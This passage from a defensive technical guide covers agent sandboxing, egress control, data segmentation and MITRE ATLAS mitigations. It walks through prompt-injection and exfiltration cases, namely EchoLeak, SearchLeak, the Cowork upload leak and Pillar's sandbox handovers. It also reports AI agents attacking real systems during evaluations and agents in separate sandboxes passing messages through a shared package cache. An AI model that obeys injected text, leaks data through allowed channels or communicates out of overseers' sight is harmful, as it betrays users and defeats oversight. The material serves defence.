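A sandbox usually reaches the network through a proxy, a program that relays traffic and compares each destination with an allowlist. The sandbox must have no other route out, or a hostile program can bypass the proxy. For a tool that only adds up spreadsheet figures, the allowlist can be empty.

Telling an agent in its prompt that it is isolated does not replace a sandbox. In July 2026, Willison reported on a review of 141,006 of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluation runs. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had attacked real systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. An operator can catch such a mistake by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox before the agent starts work.

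A program that can read a password can copy it, so Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a token that is valid for only one session. The token has fewer rights than the user, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own access.

Deno Sandbox, a commercial service that Willison described in February 2026, hides the credential even from programs that need to use it:

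1. The operator registers the secret and the host for which it is valid.
2. Inside the sandbox, the program finds a placeholder where the secret would normally be.
3. The program sends a request containing the placeholder.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real secret if the request is going to the registered host.

A hijacked program that sends the placeholder to an attacker gives away nothing useful. But while it runs, the program can still misuse the secret by making requests to the registered host, because the proxy supplies the secret each time.

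### A prompt that an employee pasted

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, in what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Most of the prompt described routine set-up work, but it included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

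With so few repetitions, the true rate for this prompt could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. The result covers only one carefully written prompt, so it doesn't show how often phishing would work in general.

The exercise falls outside the usual threat model for indirect injection, in which the attacker can't write the user's prompt. A sanitiser for tool results would never have processed the text. A rule that restricts tools after the agent reads untrusted input wouldn't have applied, because the harness treats the user's prompt as trusted. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

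Only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped this attack. A file rule that made the credentials unreadable would have been enough, as would an egress rule that blocked the outside address. Neither rule depends on who wrote the instruction or how reasonable it sounds.

The working prompt then became a hazard when staff shared it on Slack for discussion, because some of the company's agents read Slack. After someone pointed this out, the team added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

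### Files that left through an approved domain

An egress rule can fail even when the proxy enforces it exactly. An outside researcher reported such a case in Cowork to Anthropic:

1. A file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an API key, a credential that belonged to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and sent them to Anthropic's file-upload service with the attacker's key.
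3. The proxy compared the destination with its allowlist and let the request through, because Cowork can't function without contacting Anthropic's servers.
4. The service stored the files in the attacker's account.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as a grant of capabilities, because allowing a domain gives the agent every function reachable through it. The same problem can affect many common entries:

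| Approved service | Why the operator allows it | What else it may permit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | To read the company's files | Uploading files to another customer's storage |
| Code hosting | To download a project | Publishing private code in a stranger's project |
| Online banking | To pay suppliers | Adding a payee or raising a payment limit |

The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that inspects traffic to Anthropic's servers. It passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects requests made with the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make the server fetch other material. The check couldn't easily run on Anthropic's servers because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other program.

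A narrow rule therefore has to cover the operation and the account as well as the domain, which makes the proxy more complicated. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a proxy that only relays it can usually read the host name but not the requested operation or the key. To check those, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate, and every document and credential in that traffic then passes through one program in readable form.

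Such a program also needs careful review. Across its three products, Anthropic found that widely used components such as gVisor and the hypervisors held up, while the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. Three products from one company are limited evidence, but the same is probably true elsewhere, because attackers have spent years testing the standard components. An operator who needs detailed network rules can reduce the risk by allowing very few domains and writing detailed rules only for those.

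### Settings that ran before the user agreed

A boundary also has to be in place before the agent reads anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let an attacker's code run before the user had consented to anything.

In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it. The project included a settings file that told Claude Code to run a command automatically. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a folder, but it read the project's settings during start-up, before asking. The attacker's command had already run by the time the developer could answer.

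Anthropic fixed these flaws by waiting for the user to accept before reading or running a project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer with as much suspicion as a request from the internet. A stranger may have written the content, even though all three feel local.

The consent question gives only modest protection, because a developer who wants to review the project will probably accept. A stronger design would also run the project's commands in the same sandbox as the agent.

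### Misuse of a tool the agent is allowed to use

Sandboxing the Python tool does nothing against the false-account email, because the payment tool is supposed to reach the bank. The money goes to the attacker even though file, network and credential access all stay within their limits.

The industry group CoSAI distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do once it gets there. Sandboxing controls only the first. In one of CoSAI's examples, a gym reservation agent had permission to call a particular service, but nothing limited whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a specific person, resource and condition. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should never receive more authority than the first has.

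The API access in AML.M0032 can provide this kind of limit. Compare two versions of the payment tool:

```
make_payment(account, amount)
pay_order(order_number)
```

The first tool accepts any account that the model copies from an email. The second looks up the supplier, the account and the agreed amount in the company's records, and won't pay the same order twice. A hostile email can't supply an account number to the second tool, because it has no argument for one. At worst, the email can make the assistant pay a genuine supplier for a genuine order too early, so the tool should also check that the goods have arrived. The drawback is that the assistant can't pay an invoice that has no order.

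Limiting how often the agent can call a tool reduces the damage when the other checks fail. Suppose a hijacked assistant copies 10,000 order records, one per call. At ten calls a second, it would finish in about 17 minutes. With a limit of 60 calls an hour, it would take almost a week, which gives someone time to notice.

For payments, the harness needs a daily limit on the total amount paid as well as a limit on the number of calls, because a single call can move a large sum. An attacker could use up the daily limit to delay genuine payments, so the harness should ask an employee what to do when the assistant reaches it.

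Docker, which makes container software, warns in *17,600 Actions* that thousands of individually plausible actions can hide the fact that an agent has strayed from its task. It recommends checking sequences and bursts of actions instead of judging each one alone. For example, a hundred requests for order records may each look normal, but together they do not if the employee asked about a single delivery.

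### Dividing the data

Segmenting data means giving each agent run access only to the records its task requires, so it can't leak any others. The database or file store enforces this limit.

The simplest way to divide an agent's access is to separate reading from writing. Anthropic points out that an agent with read-only access to a database can be useful in far more places than one that can change live records. A hijacked agent with read-only access can't replace a supplier's account number, though it can still reveal everything it reads. Docker recommends separate permissions for reading and writing, with each credential limited to one target operation.

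Row-level rules go further and restrict an account to particular records. Suppose the company's order table covers 200 suppliers, and the assistant has to answer a question from one of them:

1. The harness identifies the supplier from the sender's authenticated address and finds its record number, 17.
2. It opens a database session for supplier 17.
3. The database adds the condition `supplier_id = 17` to every query in that session.
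4. If a hostile email makes the assistant ask for every supplier's prices, the database returns only supplier 17's.

The reply then can't quote a competitor's prices, whatever the email says and even if an employee approves the draft carelessly. The harness must supply the number, because if the model could set it, an injection could change it. A fraudster who has taken over the supplier's mailbox would still receive that supplier's own data.

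Some tasks, such as comparing prices across suppliers, need the whole table. The company can run those in a separate session that has no access to incoming mail and can't send anything outside.

A service that handles many client companies has to apply the same rule for each client, or tenant. Filtering queries on a shared table by tenant costs less than running separate databases, but a single missing filter exposes every client. Separate databases limit the harm from such a mistake. The agent's memory also has to be divided by tenant, or a note saved for one client may appear in another's session. MITRE ATLAS's entry on memory, AML.M0031, recommends authorising each memory operation within the right user, tenant, agent and session.

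Shared tools can undo these divisions. If a company-wide search tool has its own administrator account, an agent working for a junior employee can use it to read the payroll. MITRE ATLAS therefore recommends that a shared tool take on the permissions of the agent that calls it (AML.M0028), and that an agent acting for a user have no permissions that the user lacks (AML.M0027).

Retrieval indexes, which are easy to overlook, store passages from many documents so that software can find those closest in meaning to a question. If one index covers the whole company and the model is relied on to withhold restricted passages, those passages are already in its context. Filtering in ordinary software is safer, but it has to happen before the search picks the best matches. If the software picks the top five passages and then removes four that the user isn't allowed to read, the agent gets only one,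 even if the index holds other useful passages that the user is allowed to read.

Splitting the index by permission avoids both problems. Each group has its own index, and the harness searches only the ones the user may read. A document that three groups share may need three copies, and the operator has to update all of them when access changes.

Separating data by origin also helps against injection. When one search covers both internal documents and mail from strangers, an outsider's text can appear in answers about company business, as it did in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. If the supplier assistant looks up payment rules only in an index of approved policies, the search can't return the company-rule email. The assistant may still read that email in the inbox and treat it as policy, so the address rules on the mail tool are still needed.

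Short-lived tokens limit how long this access lasts. If the harness issues a ten-minute token for one supplier's orders, a thief has at most ten minutes to use it. A stolen permanent password for the whole database would work until someone noticed the theft. Expiry doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the token straight away, so the token's scope matters as much as its lifetime.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

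A sandbox restricts the program inside it, but other programs on the computer may read what that program writes. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (July 2026) introduced seven reports on flaws that their company, Pillar Security, had found in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

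Software projects make this easy because many of their files contain commands. Settings can tell an editor how to build, test or start a program, and editors often read them automatically. These conventions assume that a person wrote the settings and that someone reviewed them. Cohen and colleagues sort the flaws into four groups:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| A list of forbidden actions | The sandbox allows any dangerous action that nobody thought to list | Forbid everything by default |
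| Project settings that contain commands | A program outside the sandbox runs settings that the agent wrote | Require approval before the agent changes such files |
| Commands approved by name | A command that sounds read-only has other effects when used with certain options | Check the full command and its possible effects |
| Powerful services within reach | A service outside the sandbox does work that the agent may not do itself | Block the service unless the task needs it |

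In March 2026, Willison described a similar weakness in a data company's agent, which ran a supposedly safe command without approval. He considers lists of approved command patterns inherently unreliable and prefers to sandbox commands on the assumption that they may do anything their process can do.

The vendors disagreed about how serious the flaws were. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) reports that Cursor fixed its flaws, and that OpenAI fixed one in Codex but classed another as informational. Google judged the two Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit. Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that monitors this kind of handover. Its reports demonstrate that the flaws can be exploited, but not how often attackers exploit them.

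One of the Cursor flaws involved a settings file designed for another company's product. Miner points out that the list of files that can start a program grows as tools adopt one another's conventions, and nobody is responsible for the whole list. A rule that names individual files will therefore miss some.

A more general approach is taint tracking, in which the harness marks every file that an agent writes after reading untrusted input. Other programs can then refuse to execute those files or run them in the same sandbox. Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend recording whether a user, a project or an agent created each file. Ordinary editors and operating systems would have to act on the mark, but most of them predate agents.

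The supplier assistant has a milder version of this problem. A hostile attachment could make its Python tool save a results spreadsheet with a macro, a small program stored inside the document. The macro can do nothing in the sandbox, but when the employee opens the file, it may run with their full access. Opening the results in a viewer that can't run macros prevents this.

### Separate sandboxes with a shared channel

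Isolating each agent doesn't isolate agents from one another if they use a common service. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers this problem in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (30 September 2026). He says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and he starts with agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating.

The agents ran in separate sandboxes. Their only permitted route to the network was a shared proxy for downloading software packages, which they used as a message board. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Green reports that an internal team saw an agent posting to the board in late May but did nothing, and that the security team acted only in early July, after the traffic had crashed the proxy.

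In a passage Willison quotes, Green notes that agents left instructions for each other in the shared package cache and that these changed the recipients' behavior. He sees both components of a worm in this: text that hijacks an agent, and an agent that passes the text to the next one. Email, Slack and shared documents could serve the same role as the cache for personal agents that different people run independently. He adds that OpenAI has published evidence that models will spread self-replicating injections, although he knows of none in the wild.

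Rebuilding each sandbox from a clean image, as AML.M0032 recommends, wouldn't have cleared those messages, because they were stored in a service outside the sandboxes. An operator also has to include shared caches, folders and message channels in the isolation boundary, for example by giving each agent its own cache, or by making the shared one read-only so that agents can download packages but can't leave anything for others.

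Email is harder to segment, because the supplier assistant's job is to exchange messages with other companies. Limits on sending can still slow a worm. Suppose each hijacked assistant forwards the hostile text to 40 others and 5% of them obey it. Each hijacked assistant then hijacks two more on average (40 × 0.05), and the tenth round adds about 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a limit allowed each assistant to reach only ten others before someone removed the text, each would hijack 0.5 others on average and the outbreak would die out.

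The calculation depends heavily on the 5%. Many companies use the same few models, so wording that works on one assistant may work on most of them. At 50%, each victim would produce five more even with a limit of ten recipients. The limit would then have to cover the content of messages as well as the number of recipients. For example, the assistant could be allowed to answer suppliers only with fixed templates that ordinary software fills in from the order database. These templates leave no room for the hostile text, but they also can't answer unanticipated questions.

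## How the MITRE ATLAS mitigations fit together

AML.M0030 and AML.M0032 limit what an agent can do if hostile text reaches its model. Two other mitigations, AML.M0033 on input and output validation and AML.M0020 on guardrails, cover cleaning the text before it reaches the model.

### The entries that cover cleaning

In AML.M0033, the closest match to sanitising, MITRE recommends validating whatever passes into and out of an agent's tools and data sources. This includes enforcing a common data format, checking for leaks of sensitive information and removing possible injections or unsafe code. For the supplier assistant, the entry would cover both a sanitiser for incoming emails and a rule that the amount in a payment call must be a number.

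MITRE adds that validation should happen outside the agent. An agent that cleans its own input has to read the injection first, and may obey it. CommandSans and DataFilter meet this condition because the harness runs them before the agent's model receives the text. But a sanitiser built on a language model can still follow the instructions it is supposed to remove.

AML.M0020 is much broader. It covers rule-based and AI-based checks on prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and proposed actions, so detectors belong here. Normalisation does too, because MITRE links this entry to prompt obfuscation (AML.T0068) and recommends guardrails that decode and normalise input before inspecting it. The two entries overlap so much that it makes little difference which one a team files its sanitiser under.

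Other defences fall under several more entries:

| Defence | Closest entry |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, detectors | AML.M0020, guardrails |
| Sanitisers | AML.M0033, input and output validation |
| Delimiters and warnings in the system prompt | AML.M0021, guidelines |
| Taint rules | AML.M0030, restricting tools on untrusted data |
| Approval by an employee | AML.M0029, human in the loop |
| Sandboxes, egress control, divided data | AML.M0032, segmentation |
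| A planner that never reads untrusted text | None |

The last row shows a gap in the catalogue. A team could argue that CaMeL belongs under AML.M0030 or AML.M0032, but neither entry describes giving untrusted text to a separate model from the one that chooses actions. Someone who works only from the catalogue could miss the design that best withstands reworded attacks.

### The links in the July 2026 release

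For each mitigation, ATLAS lists the attack techniques that it helps against. The table shows these links for three of the entries.

| Technique | What the attacker does | AML.M0030 | AML.M0032 | AML.M0033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0006 Active Scanning | Probes exposed services | – | Yes | – |
| AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection | Gets malicious instructions to the model | – | – | Yes |
| AML.T0051.000 Direct | Types them as a user | – | – | Yes |
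| AML.T0051.001 Indirect | Plants them in content the model reads | – | – | Yes |
| AML.T0051.002 Triggered | Plants them for a later action or event to set off | – | – | Yes |
| AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | Makes the agent use its tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AML.T0085 Data from AI Services | Collects sensitive data through an AI service | – | Yes | – |
| AML.T0085.000 RAG Databases | Collects it from a searchable document store | – | Yes | – |
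| AML.T0085.001 AI Agent Tools | Collects it through the agent's tools | – | Yes | – |
| AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sends data out through a tool call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AML.T0098 AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Searches the agent's tools for credentials | – | Yes | – |
| AML.T0101 Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Uses a tool to destroy data | Yes | – | – |

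ATLAS links neither AML.M0030 nor AML.M0032 to prompt injection itself. That is correct, because a tool restriction blocks some of the actions a model attempts when it follows instructions in a hostile email, but doesn't stop the model from following them.

The hidden-text email attack uses several of these techniques in turn. It begins as an indirect injection, makes the assistant search the mailbox for contracts, and then makes it send them to an outside address. A sanitiser can act on the injection, dividing the data can limit what the search finds, and a taint rule can block the outgoing message.

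Besides AML.M0033, six ATLAS mitigations are linked to prompt injection: access control for production systems, guardrails, guidelines, alignment training, logging and red-teaming. Logging and red-teaming help a company find attacks or weaknesses, and access control doesn't stop an outsider who can attack by sending an email. Prevention at this stage therefore depends on a filter that recognises hostile text or a model that ignores it, and adaptive attacks have beaten both.

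The false-account email doesn't fit the injection rows because it contains no instruction. It is closer to AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), which includes placing false information in a source that an agent's tool reads. ATLAS links only one mitigation to this technique, AML.M0020, and recommends using it to reject untrusted or malicious content. A guardrail would need the company's own records to identify this email as such content.

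### A trigger and a fixed boundary

AML.M0030 restricts an agent's tools according to what the agent has read. An assistant that has opened only company records keeps all its tools, then loses some when it opens a stranger's email. One agent can therefore use powerful tools and read untrusted input at different times, provided the harness labels every source correctly. AML.M0032 doesn't need labels, because a sandbox without network access can't send data out, whatever the agent has read.

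This difference mattered in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt, where a network block would have stopped the theft but a taint rule would not have triggered.

But a sandbox doesn't stop the supplier assistant from paying the wrong account. Under AML.M0030, the harness can still ask the employee to confirm a payment. Each mitigation can therefore prevent some failures that the other misses, although a company that sets up both badly can still lose money.

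For the supplier assistant, the difference is smaller than it appears because its taint restrictions are on most of the time. The company could make most of them permanent without limiting the assistant much further, and would then not have to depend on the labels. AML.M0030 is more useful for an agent that works mainly on internal documents and occasionally opens external content.

MITRE assigns AML.M0030 to deployment, and AML.M0032 to both deployment and the earlier stage when a team works out its business needs and data. Starting segmentation early makes sense because a shared database or document index is much easier to split before several agents depend on it.

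### What a link does and doesn't mean

Each link pairs a mitigation with a technique and briefly explains the connection, but gives no test result or measure of strength. It records the judgement of the catalogue's maintainers. Cunningham and Dotter describe how MITRE has expanded the catalogue with industry. For example, ATLAS links guardrails (AML.M0020) to prompt injection because they can block harmful inputs. Guardrails can block stock attacks but are much less effective against adaptive ones.

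A mitigation can help against a technique even if ATLAS doesn't link the two. ATLAS links data destruction to AML.M0030 but not to AML.M0032. This looks like an oversight, because a sandbox can give an agent a folder in which it can't delete files, and a limit on tool calls would slow down mass deletion.

Self-replicating prompts (AML.T0061) are a similar case. ATLAS links them to guardrails, guidelines and alignment training but not to segmentation, although MITRE says segmentation is meant to keep a compromise from spreading.

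Three relevant techniques have no listed mitigation at all:

- **Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094).** The attacker's instructions wait for a later message, as in the email attack on Gemini. A longer-lasting taint would help.
- **Escape to Host (AML.T0105).** The attacker breaks out of a container or virtual machine. A stronger sandbox would help, as would stopping the agent from changing its own security settings.
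- **LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077).** The attacker gets the model to put private data into an answer in such a way that displaying the answer sends the data out.

MITRE updates the catalogue often, so a team should check the current version before relying on these links or gaps. The third gap matters most here because researchers used response rendering to steal data from a widely used product.

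### EchoLeak: from the inbox to the answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak this data without the employee clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, published an advisory on 11 June, and said that no customers had been affected. ATLAS lists the attack as case AML.CS0059.

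The email first had to get past a classifier that blocks suspected injections, which is a guardrail under AML.M0020. According to the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the classifier let the email through. The discoverers had addressed its instructions to the employee who received it, without mentioning AI or Copilot, much as in the company-rule email.

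In its record of the case, MITRE classes this wording as prompt obfuscation, for which it recommends decoding and normalising the input. But the wording is plain business language, so there is nothing to decode. A sanitiser under AML.M0033 might well have failed too, since CommandSans, for instance, learned to keep instructions addressed to people. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, but not impossible, to detect.

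The email then stayed in the inbox until an employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved it. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many common office topics. Copilot searched outside mail and internal documents together, so AML.M0032 could have helped. With separate indexes, a question about an internal project would not have retrieved the email.

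Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack fails by design if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. That is right for those questions, but an employee who asked for a summary of recent emails would still bring the hostile email into the context, possibly alongside confidential messages.

Once in the context, the instructions directed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information it could access. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, the limit that MITRE recommends in AML.M0027 and links to this kind of data theft. The limit worked as intended, but the theft still succeeded because the employee's own mail and files were valuable enough to steal.

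### EchoLeak: from the answer to the attacker

Copilot couldn't send email itself, so the instructions made it include an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's web address. To display the image, the browser automatically requests it from that address, which sends the data to whoever runs the server. Two safeguards should have prevented this.

Copilot had a filter that removed external links and images from its answers, a form of output validation under AML.M0033. The answers use Markdown, a simple formatting language with several ways to write the same link, and the filter recognised the usual one but missed another. It would have been safer to convert the answer into the form the browser displays and then check every address in it. Normalising untrusted input before checking it follows the same principle.

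The other safeguard was the page's content security policy, a list of servers from which the browser may load images. This is a form of egress control, so AML.M0032 is the closest entry. The policy blocked requests to the attacker's server, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address passed to it. The researchers pointed the image at this service, which passed the data on to their server. They had already found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation.

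Claude Cowork's allowlist failed in much the same way. Microsoft's policy would have worked if its allowlist had contained only services that return stored images. Microsoft could also have prevented this leak by not displaying images in answers.

The answer didn't name the hostile email as a source either, because the email told its recipient not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Software outside the model can list every document the search retrieved, whatever the model writes. Such a list wouldn't have stopped the leak, but it would have given the employee or an investigator a clue.

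AML.M0030 would have done little in this case because the browser made the final request, so the harness had no tool call to block. Restricting tool calls could have helped earlier if Copilot had needed another search after reading the email. But Ravia notes that the attack could leak anything already in the context, including the chat history and files Copilot had just fetched. A rule based on who may read the data, such as the permitted-flow rule in FIDES, could have stopped the leak only if its designers had treated displaying an image as sending data.

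Reddy and Gujral list eight defences and judge, without running experiments, which stages of the attack each would stop. They expect four to prevent the automatic leak: lists of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a signed image relay and human review. With a signed relay, the company's software signs each image address it approves, and the relay refuses any address without a valid signature. An injected instruction can make the model write an address, but the model cannot sign it.

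It is too optimistic to expect tags around external text to stop the model from obeying the email, because adaptive attacks have easily beaten similar markers. The address controls are a better choice because they don't depend on how the model reads the email, but the Teams case shows that someone has to choose the addresses carefully.

### The same weakness a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has since fixed it. This time, the victim had to click a link to Microsoft's own website. Copilot treated part of the link's address as a search request and followed the instructions in it. A taint rule probably would not have triggered, because the text arrived as though the user had typed it.

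Copilot's output filter failed because it turned any markup in the answer into harmless text only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and had already requested the attacker's image by the time the filter ran. An output check therefore has to run before each part of an answer is displayed, which may mean holding back a link or image until the model has finished writing it.

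The content security policy again allowed a service that could relay the data, Bing's image search, which fetches a picture from any address it receives. Varonis warns that data could leave through any approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. Under AML.M0032, a team should therefore test whether each service on its allowlist will contact an outside address on request, and remove or restrict any that will.
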